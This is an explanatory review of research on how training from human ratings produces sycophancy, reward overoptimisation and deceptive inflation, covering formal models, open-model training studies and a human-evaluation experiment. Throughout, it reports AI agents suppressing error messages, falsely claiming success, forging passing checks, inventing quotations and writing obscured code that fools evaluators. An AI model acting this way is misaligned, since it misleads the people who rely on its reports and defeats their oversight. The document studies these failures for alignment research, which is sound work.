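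These results support the theory, with some limits. The instruction to support the user probably changed the style of the answers as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth, so part of the measured gap may reflect a preference for encouraging prose. Because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers, the test shows only that a reward model's bias carries over from one generator to another, not that it predicts the outcome of a full training run. The PPO comparison involves one pair of models, and all three reward models are small.

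### A penalty on agreement

Developers who can't remove the bias from the ratings can correct the reward instead. Suppose they subtract an amount $\lambda$ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. Training now multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{-\beta\lambda}\,m_1/m_0$. Agreement stays at its starting level if this factor equals 1, which gives

$$\lambda^{*} = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

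The formula for $\lambda^{*}$ includes the maximum because no penalty is needed when training would reduce agreement anyway. In the 60–40 example, $m_1/m_0$ is $1.5^{\beta}$, so $\lambda^{*}$ is $\ln 1.5$ (0.405) at every level of pressure. This penalty cancels the reward gap, so the odds stay at 0.25 and the trained model agrees 20% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty changes the ordinary RLHF policy as little as possible, measured by KL divergence, while keeping the model from agreeing more often than it did at the start. It lowers the reward for every agreeing answer by the same amount, so training still favours clear answers over muddled ones, both among answers that agree and among those that correct the user. But the penalty only stops training from adding sycophancy, so the 20% that was there at the start remains.

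A separate $\lambda$ for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts. It keeps agreement steady on average but lets it rise on some prompts and fall on others. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tried a similar method in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to detect sycophancy inside the reward model, and subtracted its output from the reward. Optimising the corrected reward made several open models less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues did not test their own penalty, so nobody has shown that their minimal correction preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

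Either version needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief. If a detector misses one in five agreeing answers in the 60–40 example, the starting model's answers are 16% detected agreement, 4% undetected agreement and 80% correction. Training at $\beta = 10$ with a penalty of 0.405 multiplies the undetected part by about 58 relative to the rest. After training, the model agrees 76% of the time, but detected agreement has fallen from 16% to 5%.

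The detector will probably miss some sycophantic answers, because users often imply their beliefs without stating them, and an answer can endorse a belief through what it mentions or leaves out. Detecting sycophancy also requires knowing that the user is wrong. Developers can use trivia questions whose answers they already know, but on a hard-to-supervise task the raters may have favoured agreement precisely because they couldn't tell whether the user was right. Penalising all agreement would avoid this problem, but it would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right.

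### What happens in open training runs

Apart from incidents such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, the most useful evidence comes from open models whose developers release a copy after each stage of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined three such models with three to eight billion parameters: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. They tested whether each copy gave up correct answers under pressure, echoed the user's opinions, and flattered users who asked for personal advice.

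Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which models learn to imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged.

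These mixed results are compatible with the theory, which predicts that sycophancy rises only where the reward favours agreement. But they count against the common view that sycophancy comes mainly from preference training, at least in small open models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews older evidence, which also conflicts. One study found sycophancy in models that had only been pretrained, a later check did not find it in OpenAI's base models, and a comparison of 17 models found that alignment training amplifies it. Yang and colleagues add that frontier models wrote much of the data for supervised fine-tuning. Those models had gone through preference training themselves, so some of its effects may have entered the open models earlier than the comparison of training stages suggests.

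Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect in OLMo 3. When a user objected to the model's correct answer to a factual question, the model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards. The preference training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

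The cause in this case seems to be which models wrote the answers. In half of the data that Blank and colleagues examined, a large model wrote every preferred answer and a very small one wrote every rejected answer, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to a user's objection. Training on this half alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the labels reduced it to 0.6%. Raters who favour agreement do not explain this case. Agreement appeared in 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones, and when only one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, it was preferred just 10.6% of the time.

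The policy apparently learned to resemble the large model in general, even in a habit that barely appeared in the training pairs. Filtering out agreeing answers would therefore remove little, and discarding up to 60,000 pairs chosen by a more sophisticated method did not help either. Blank and colleagues also report that AI judges or fixed rules based on model size, not human raters, set the preferences in the OLMo 3 data they studied, and that an AI judge set those for Tülu 3. The results for these two models thus provide little evidence of how strongly training amplifies human bias.

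### Errors that only the reward model makes

In the 60–40 example, the reward model accurately represents what raters prefer. Real reward models learn from limited data and also make mistakes that no rater would make. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a policy exploits those mistakes.

Human ratings would have cost too much, so researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. They had this "gold" model label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the small reward models and scored the results with the gold model. The small models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and later fell.

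Simple formulas fitted the gold score well. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the improvement was

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b' \log d)$$

where $a$, $b$, $a'$ and $b'$ are constants that depend on the reward model. For best-of-$n$ the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

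Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. Like stopping training early, a KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. The researchers warn that this last result may depend on the details of their training setup.

Ordinary noise can't explain the fall in true quality. If a reward model's errors follow a bell curve and are independent of true quality, answers with higher scores are still better on average, though by less than the scores suggest. If quality and error vary equally, half of the apparent gain is real. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding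 length far beyond the point where it helps.

Later studies found the same rise and fall in other training setups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports it for rewards based on written criteria. In one medical experiment, the score on the training criteria kept rising to 72%, while a separate measure of quality peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined.

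Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. In the simplest version of their theory, a 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. The theory also suggests that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow with $\log M$, since going further mostly exploits errors.

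*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward does no harm if it is too high by the same amount for every answer, but does harm if its errors favour particular answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a reward that tracks quality well on the two answers that make up 98% of a model's output, but gives its highest score to a third answer that is rare and worse than both. The reward looks accurate until training makes the third answer common.

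### Rare answers with extreme scores

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the reward as true quality plus an error. They show that whether a KL penalty can protect against such errors depends on how common very large ones are.

An error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the chance of an error greater than $t$ is $1/t^3$. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one answer in a billion. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of average reward, for a KL divergence of only about 0.15. A policy that gives answers with errors above 100,000 0.1% of the time gains at least 100 points, for a KL divergence of about 0.03. Continuing this pattern, the average reward grows without limit as the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. True quality need not improve, because the policy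 behaves like the starting model nearly all the time.

This doesn't work if the error is normally distributed. With a standard deviation of 1, giving answers with errors above 1,000 even 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 5,000. More generally, if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

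Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for extreme scores with a method designed to attack language models, but the highest-scoring answers they found were far too improbable to be worth exploiting. They could not search every possible answer, so they may have missed rarer extremes.

This does not explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think it fell because the reward model's errors depend on the quality of the answer. In one of their examples, a reward model is right on average at every level of quality, but its scores are noisy for mediocre answers and exact for very good and very bad ones. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers that the model overrates by chance, so strong selection for high scores produces mediocre work even though no error is heavy-tailed.

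Heavy tails also affect best-of-$N$, but less severely. In simulations with independent errors, *Whether or Where?* (2026) found that bell-curve errors never made true quality fall, up to $N = 512$. Clearly heavy-tailed errors made true quality rise and then fall at all six tested levels of correlation between reward and quality. A higher correlation delayed the fall and made it smaller. Choosing from $N$ answers can make an answer at most $N$ times as likely as before, so it can't make a one-in-a-billion answer common, as training a policy can. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy tails, best-of-$N$ can inflate the reward only slowly as $N$ grows.

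### Bias that a perfect reward model still learns

The experiment by Gao and colleagues leaves out rater bias because it defines the gold model's scores as correct. They note that labels that differ from what people really want are another source of overoptimisation. In Wen and colleagues' terms, the experiment covers the gap between the training reward and the human rating, while the 60–40 example concerns the gap between the human rating and true quality.

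The two gaps need different remedies. More comparisons and larger reward models reduce the reward model's own errors, but in the 60–40 example they only bring the learned reward difference closer to 0.405. Collecting new ratings during training helps when the policy has found answers that people dislike, because raters can mark them down and developers can retrain the reward model. If people like the answers, the new ratings will match the old ones. With a stronger KL penalty, training amplifies rater bias less but still amplifies it, because agreement grows at any $\beta$ above zero.

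One problem can also add to the other. In the WebGPT data that Singhal and colleagues studied, the reward model exaggerated the raters' slight preference for longer answers before policy training began.

Human evaluation can reveal the reward model's own errors, because people's ratings fall while the reward rises. It is much worse at revealing biases that the evaluators share. In the example, the model trained at $\beta = 10$ agrees with the user's false belief 93.5% of the time. If raters with the same 60–40 preference compared its answers with the starting model's, they would prefer the trained model about 57% of the time, and its developers would probably conclude that it had improved.

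## When raters cannot see what the model did

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by having people compare short video clips of its attempts. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

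These raters knew what a grasp was and had no particular bias towards fake ones. But a real grasp and a fake one looked much the same from that camera angle, so more patient or more expert raters could easily have made the same mistake. In the lease example, by contrast, a rater with more time could have read clause 31.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar limit in other robot tasks. The standard rewards for those tasks penalise large torques, meaning forceful use of the motors. Raters can't see torque in a one- or two-second clip, so the researchers dropped the penalty. That was reasonable for testing the method, but a developer who wanted to protect the motors could not have relied on those ratings.

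### What a rater infers from a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned this problem into a mathematical model. An agent goes through a sequence of states $s$, which includes everything that happens during a run. The return $G(s)$ is the total true reward for that run. The rater sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log file. She knows that her view is partial, so she considers which runs could have produced this log and how likely each one is. Her belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$ is the probability she gives to run $s'$, and she rates the log by its expected return:

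$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

When the rater compares two runs, her choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with $G_{\text{obs}}$ as the score. An ordinary reward model doesn't account for her limited view, so with unlimited comparisons it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant, instead of the $G$ that the developers wanted. Training then maximises the policy's average observed return, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, instead of its average true return, $J(\pi)$. A policy can raise $J_{\text{obs}}$ by doing good work that the rater can see or by making bad work look good.

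Lang and colleagues define two errors for each run:

$$E^{+}(s) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big), \qquad E^{-}(s) = \max\big(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big)$$

The overestimation error $E^{+}$ is the amount by which the rater thinks the run went better than it did, and the underestimation error $E^{-}$ is the amount by which she thinks it went worse. They use the averages of these errors over a policy's runs, $\bar E^{+}(\pi)$ and $\bar E^{-}(\pi)$, to define two failures relative to a reference policy:

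- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and a higher observed return.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference but a lower true return.

Despite its name, deceptive inflation does not require intent. Overjustification is the less intuitive of the two, since it leaves the rater better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole of a weekly one-hour meeting telling an adviser about last week's work, when fifteen minutes would be enough. The adviser learns more about the work, but the project suffers because no time is left to plan the next steps.

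The main theorem compares a policy that is optimal for the observed return but not for the true return with one that is optimal for the true return but not for the observed return. If the same events always produce the same observation, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the second. The proof is short. For any policy,

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^{+}(\pi) - \bar E^{-}(\pi)$$

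The first policy has a higher observed return and a lower true return than the second, so its observed return minus its true return is larger. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the first policy must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation together with the higher observed return is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with the lower true return is called overjustification.

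This argument works for any two policies that differ in this way, even if neither is optimal, so it also covers ordinary training runs, which stop well short of the optimum. If training raises the observed return and lowers the true one, at least one of the two failures has occurred. The theorem doesn't predict how often this happens or how much harm it does. Also, misleading the rater doesn't always mean choosing badly. Lang and colleagues construct one case in which the best action looks better than it is, and another in which training picks an action that is better than it looks but still much worse than the best one.

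### An agent that hides its errors

An agent that installs software might succeed 60% of the time, where a success is worth 1 and a failure 0. One version leaves error messages in the log, so its log is clean only when the installation worked. Another version succeeds just as often but suppresses the error messages, so its log is always clean. The rater sees only the log, can't tell the two versions apart, and believes 90% of clean logs come from successful installations.

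| | Honest agent | Hiding agent |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Runs with a clean log | 60% | 100% |
| Average rating | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Average overestimation error | 0 | 0.36 |
| Average underestimation error | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The honest agent gets 0.9 on the 60% of runs that succeed and 0 on the rest. The hiding agent gets 0.9 every time, including the 40% of runs that fail. The two agents are equally good at installing software, but the hiding agent scores higher through deceptive inflation.

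The hiding agent's rating also doesn't depend on how often it succeeds. If it never succeeded, it would still average 0.90, the same as an honest agent that always succeeded. Once a model has learned to hide its errors, these ratings don't reward it for making fewer.

The advantage disappears if the rater knows which agent she is dealing with and how it behaves. She then knows that a clean log always means success if it comes from the honest agent, but only 60% of the time if it comes from the hiding agent, so both agents get an average rating of 0.60. Lang and colleagues prove that any rater who knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about its environment rates it correctly on average, even if she observes nothing. They consider such a rater unrealistic. In the example, she would already need to know the success rate that her ratings were supposed to measure.

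Suspecting every clean log is much less effective. If the rater still can't tell the agents apart but lowers her estimate for every clean log to 60%, the hiding agent averages 0.60 and the honest one 0.36. Hiding errors raises an agent's average as long as the rater scores a clean log higher than a visible error.

A rater's suspicion helps more if a hidden failure is worse than a visible one, perhaps because nobody repairs it. If a hidden failure is worth −1, the hiding agent's true average falls to 0.20. A rater who trusts 90% of clean logs still gives that agent 0.80, compared with 0.48 for the honest agent. She would have to value a hidden failure below −9 before the agent stopped gaining by hiding one. If she trusted only 60% of clean logs, −1.5 would be enough.

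Lang and colleagues work through a similar case in which an agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. A failed CUDA installation costs 5 points, and hiding the failure costs a further $r$. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks with probability $p$ that the agent hid a failure, and otherwise that it never tried. Hiding a failure then looks better than showing it whenever

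$$p < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r = 1$, training favours concealment unless the rater is more than 83% sure that silence conceals a failure. Lang and colleagues checked the formula by training small simulated agents on the choices of an artificial rater. The agents switched from hiding errors to ordinary logging at the point the formula predicted.

A very suspicious rater causes a different problem. Suppose that CUDA would install successfully only 10% of the time, so the best plan is to stop after installing the drivers, for a true return of 1. If the rater is 90% sure that silence hides a failure, she will rate stopping very poorly. Training then favours attempting the installation in full view, for an average true return of −2.5. This is called overjustification: the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, because the rater prefers a visible failure to silence.

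In another example, the agent's task is to install NumPy, a Python package. The ordinary command works half the time and prints nothing when it does. If the rater is 90% confident that silence means success, the trained agent skips the installation. If she is only 10% confident, it prints a long log that she would prefer not to read. Both behaviors are worse than running the ordinary command.

For some tasks, training will not produce the best behaviour whichever observation the rater prefers. Lang and colleagues describe a task with three outcomes, where the best outcome looks identical to the second and the third looks different. The action that leads to the best outcome occasionally produces the third instead. If the rater prefers the appearance that the first two outcomes share, training selects the action that always produces that appearance over the one that usually leads to the best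 outcome. If she prefers the appearance of the third outcome, training selects that outcome.

### Using the rater's beliefs to interpret her ratings

Developers could try to correct for the rater's limited view by modelling what she believes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) applies this idea to the robot hand. If developers know that the rater thought the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat her approval as a reason to reward grasping rather than what the hand actually did.

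In the software example, developers see that the rater gives a clean log 0.9. If they also know that she believes it means success 90% of the time and a hidden failure 10% of the time, they can write

$$0.9 = 0.9\,v_{\text{success}} + 0.1\,v_{\text{hidden failure}}$$

The true values, 1 for a success and 0 for a hidden failure, satisfy this equation. So do 0.5 and 4.5, but those values would train the agent to fail quietly. To rule out such wrong values, developers could show the rater a log that proves the installation worked, such as the output of a test. Her rating of that log would give the value of a success, and the equation would then give the value of a hidden failure.

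Lang and colleagues work out what remains unknown in general. Let $\mathbf{B}$ be the table of the rater's beliefs and $\Gamma$ the operation that adds up the rewards of individual states into a return. Even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of $\mathbf{B}$, her choices determine the true return only up to a constant and an element of

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

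The first part, $\ker \mathbf{B}$, contains every change to the return that leaves all her expected ratings the same. The second, $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$, contains every return that rewards for individual states can produce. If the two sets share only zero, developers can recover the true return. They can do so in the NumPy example but not in the CUDA example, where a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The ratings there determine only a weighted average of the returns with and without suppression, so a reward that greatly overvalues suppression can still fit them perfectly.

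The researchers compared this method with ordinary RLHF in four settings drawn from the two examples. Ordinary RLHF never found the best action, while the version that used the rater's beliefs found it in three of the four. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the ratings left the true return ambiguous in that setting too. The simulations had only a handful of states, and the researchers gave the method the rater's exact beliefs.

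The paper also proves that small mistakes about the raters' beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred return, if no ambiguity remains. When ambiguity remains, a return that fits the ratings can lead to a worse policy than ignoring the raters' limited view would.

Nobody could write down a person's beliefs about every possible run of a real agent. Lang and Forré therefore assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program is simple or has a security hole. In their model, the rater gives each feature a value, then adds up the values, weighting each by how strongly she thinks the feature is present.

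This version also covers raters who see everything but don't understand all of it. In one example, a rater reviews four blocks of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. She believes none of the blocks has a vulnerability, so her ratings don't show how she values one. A reward that favours vulnerabilities would fit her ratings as well as the correct reward does. Adding a fifth block with a vulnerability she notices solves the problem, even though she still misses the first one. This works only if the developers know which vulnerability she noticed.

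Knowing the rater's exact list of features might not be necessary. Lang and Forré prove that a broader model of her beliefs is enough if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but their paper is theoretical and does not test this.

### How far the assumptions hold for real agents

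The rater in this theory considers every run that could have produced a log and computes an expected return. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but they expect real raters to do at least as badly. That seems plausible for deceptive inflation, since a careless rater is probably easier to mislead. But the exact thresholds, such as 83%, depend on this idealised rater and shouldn't be taken as estimates for real people.

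The theory also leaves out false reports by the agent, which probably make the problem worse. It assumes that the rater's observations depend only on what happened, so the agent can suppress an error message but can't tell her that everything went well. Lang and colleagues mention an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the savings are growing. Many current agents write the summary that the user reads, and misleading the user there is much easier than tampering with a log.

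Raters often see only part of what a model did. When Lang and colleagues wrote, ChatGPT users could give a thumbs up to an answer based on web pages they hadn't seen. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a user who asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to tidy their desktop. The user couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. A user who rated the result before noticing the loss might well have approved it.

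Developers can give raters a better view, as the researchers did with the robot hand. But a long-running agent may produce thousands of lines of logs, and a rater who has full access but only a few minutes will judge the work without reading them all. Raters could also wait until they know the outcome, if it becomes clear soon enough.

### Evidence from language-model agents

Lang and Forré cite two training experiments with simulated raters that fit the theory. In Cloud and colleagues (2024), the overseer couldn't tell whether an agent had reached a diamond (good) or a ghost (bad), and the agent learned to approach the ghost. In Denison and colleagues (2024), a language model altered a file without the evaluator's knowledge to make an unfinished checklist look complete.

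More recent studies measure how often finished agents report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs by models from eight families. Where only the agent could act on the system, false claims of success made up 44–52% of all failures. Where a simulated user could also check the system's state, they made up 3%. The theory predicts this pattern, but the tasks may also have differed in other ways. Advani also found that judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished the job.

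*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that some agents wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check. They did this most often on open-ended, science-style tasks with no automatic check to catch it.

These studies can't establish that training on ratings caused the behaviour. A simpler explanation for some of it is that the agent may not know it failed. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that agents detected faults 32 percentage points less often when there was no error message. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents generally reported a failure honestly when told that a tool had failed, but mostly made up results when they had to infer the failure. An agent that had learned to conceal failures from its raters should also conceal the ones it was told about.

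Models don't report success falsely only because they are unaware of a failure. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) gave six models tasks in which a tool call had failed, and people labelled the 3,600 responses. The models falsely reported success in 22.8% of responses under the baseline instructions, 9.3% when told to be transparent about failures, and 0.8% when required to follow structured rules about evidence. Since the instructions made such a difference, the models must often have had enough information to report the failure correctly. By default they sometimes didn't use it, perhaps because of training on ratings or simply a habit of ending with good news.

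## The experiment in which trained models misled human evaluators, and the dispute over it

Researchers can test whether training on approval makes a model more misleading only by having people judge the same model's outputs before and after training, on tasks with known answers. Wen and colleagues ran such an experiment and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Their models were hardly any better at the tasks after RLHF, but people accepted the models' wrong outputs much more often.

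Some later work treats this result as a finding about ordinary training. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how changes in reward alter a model's behaviour, cites it as evidence of a "performance illusion" in standard RLHF. But *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, December 2025) argues that faults in the training code may have caused much of the effect.

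### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task used questions from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Panels of three to five people with no time limit had decided the correct answers. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose one and write an argument for it. Only the choice affected the correctness score, so guessing would score 50%.

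The programming task came from APPS, a set of algorithm problems with an average of 34 tests each. The model had to write a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test.

Both tasks have clear right answers, so the researchers could measure true quality. They made the tasks hard to supervise by limiting the evaluators' time. The evaluators had three minutes to read a 5,000-token passage that would take most people about fifteen.

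The researchers started with two models of seven billion parameters each. They used a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on 531 answers with arguments for reading, and DeepSeek-Coder fine-tuned on 2,148 reference solutions for programming. They then trained these models with PPO against three different rewards.

The reading task used two reward models. The task-specific one learned from people's judgments of answers and arguments in an earlier study of AI debate, where the judges had no time limit. The general one learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users submit a prompt, read answers from two models and pick the better one.

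The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they built a reward by hand. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly checked programs by running simple tests of their own, 2.4 per program on average. The researchers therefore set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem and 0 if it didn't. They judged a test's simplicity by how many of the starting model's programs passed it.

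This predicted the evaluators' verdicts fairly well, though it sounds crude. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one evaluator's verdicts and another's. The correlation between the verdicts and true correctness was only 0.49.

### How people judged the outputs

Wen and colleagues hired 45 freelancers for the reading task and kept 35 after a trial round. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. They hired 20 computer science or electronic engineering students for the programming task and kept 10. The trial round removed people who simply agreed with the model, wrote careless tests or seemed to submit verdicts written by ChatGPT. Those who remained were probably harder to fool than typical crowdworkers.

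Evaluators on the reading task saw the question, the full passage, both answer options and the model's argument. Evaluators on the programming task had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. No evaluator judged the same question twice or knew which version of the model had produced an output.

Evaluators chose one of five levels of confidence that the output was correct, from 0% to 100%. Anything above 50% counted as approval, so "not sure" counted as disapproval.

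The researchers paid evaluators more for correct verdicts. In the reading task, evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for any other. In the programming task, a fully confident verdict earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, a 75% confident verdict earned $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, and an unsure verdict earned $2. An evaluator who had no idea whether a program was correct would therefore earn $5 on average by guessing with full confidence, but only $2 by admitting doubt. This is why Wen and colleagues warn against reading the confidence levels as true probabilities. The pay scheme was the same for both versions of the model, so it doesn't explain why evaluators did worse on one of them.

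Each comparison used 250 questions. Both versions were right on 100 of these, both were wrong on another 100, and only one was right on the remaining 50. The researchers reweighted the results to match how often each case occurs. They calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both versions got wrong, so that neither version had an easier set.

### What changed after training

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
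|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluation error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The paper's abstract reports that the false positive rate rose by 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. These figures are percentage points, and the relative increases were about 59% and 62%.

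Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups. With the general reward, it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff*. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

The changes in approval and error also show which outputs gained the extra approval. Let $a$ be the share of outputs that are wrong but approved, and $c$ the share that are correct. Approvals consist of wrong outputs that people approve and correct outputs that people approve. Errors consist of wrong outputs that people approve and correct outputs that people reject. Adding the two rates counts $a$ twice and every correct output once:

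$$\text{approval} + \text{error} = 2a + c$$

With the general reward, approval rose by 9.4 points, error rose by 7.4 and correctness fell by 1.8, so the share of answers that were wrong but approved ($a$) rose by 9.3 points. Wrong answers therefore accounted for nearly all of the increase in approval. The same is true in programming if correctness did not change. With the task-specific reward, again assuming no change in correctness, the share of answers that were wrong but approved rose by 10.8 points, and the share that were correct and approved fell by about 5. Training with that reward seems to have made the model's correct answers slightly less convincing.

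Evaluators also became more confident in some of their mistakes. In the reading task, they more often assigned 100% confidence to wrong answers after the model was trained. In the programming task, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because the evaluators knew the problems were hard and didn't expect any program to be free of bugs.

### How the outputs misled people

Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. One question asked about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. Both versions wrongly chose the option that publishers would have more money. The starting version gave a loose argument about lower costs. The trained version invented quotations that included named researchers and figures in the billions, and an evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics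 indicate that the answer is correct".

Some of the quotations were genuine but selective. For one science-fiction story, readers had to say whether rulers called the Belphins were robots or an alien race. Both the starting model and the trained model argued for the wrong option, an alien race, quoting fragments of the story. An evaluator noticed that the starting model's quotation didn't support its claim, but thought the trained model had provided the evidence needed.

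The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. The starting model sometimes started out defending one option and ended up defending the other, so the evaluator could tell that something was wrong. After training, the model usually stuck to its choice. Its remaining errors tended to be bad steps in otherwise sensible reasoning, and evaluators often missed these.

In programming, an incorrect program from the starting model typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote, while incorrect programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. This is roughly what the reward would produce, since it was based on passing two simple tests and left out the other 32 or so. The model had no access to the evaluators' tests, but those were simple too.

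The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, which split a program into named parts, and more complicated branching. In one case, the starting model put its main check in a separate function, where the evaluator could easily find the mistake, while the trained model wrote nested loops and conditions. The evaluator resorted to running tests on the trained model's program, which all passed, and accepted it. The accepted program passed only 26.8% of the full APPS tests, while the starting model's rejected program passed 58.3%.

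Evaluators often began by looking for errors that crash a program in unusual cases, such as reading past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these errors. On a problem about whether a cinema clerk can give everyone in a queue their change, an evaluator quickly rejected the starting model's program for an error of this kind. The trained model's program had no such error to alert the evaluator, and it passed all five tests the evaluator wrote.

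These examples help explain the numbers, but Wen and colleagues selected them, and most don't show how common each tactic was. The measurements of program structure are firmer evidence because they cover the incorrect programs as a group.

### Checks on the human study

Wen and colleagues compared each evaluator's error rate on the two versions to check whether a few gullible evaluators could have produced the averages. The error rate was higher on the trained version for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. Paired t-tests gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The programming result is weaker because it depends on only ten people.

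Evaluators do not seem to have made less effort with the trained model. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions, which shows that the time limit was tight. In programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained version, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, with greater variety. The experiment did not test how much of the effect would remain if people had half an hour.

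The most informative check was a control in which the researchers rewarded the model for true correctness and repeated the human study on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the original rewards.

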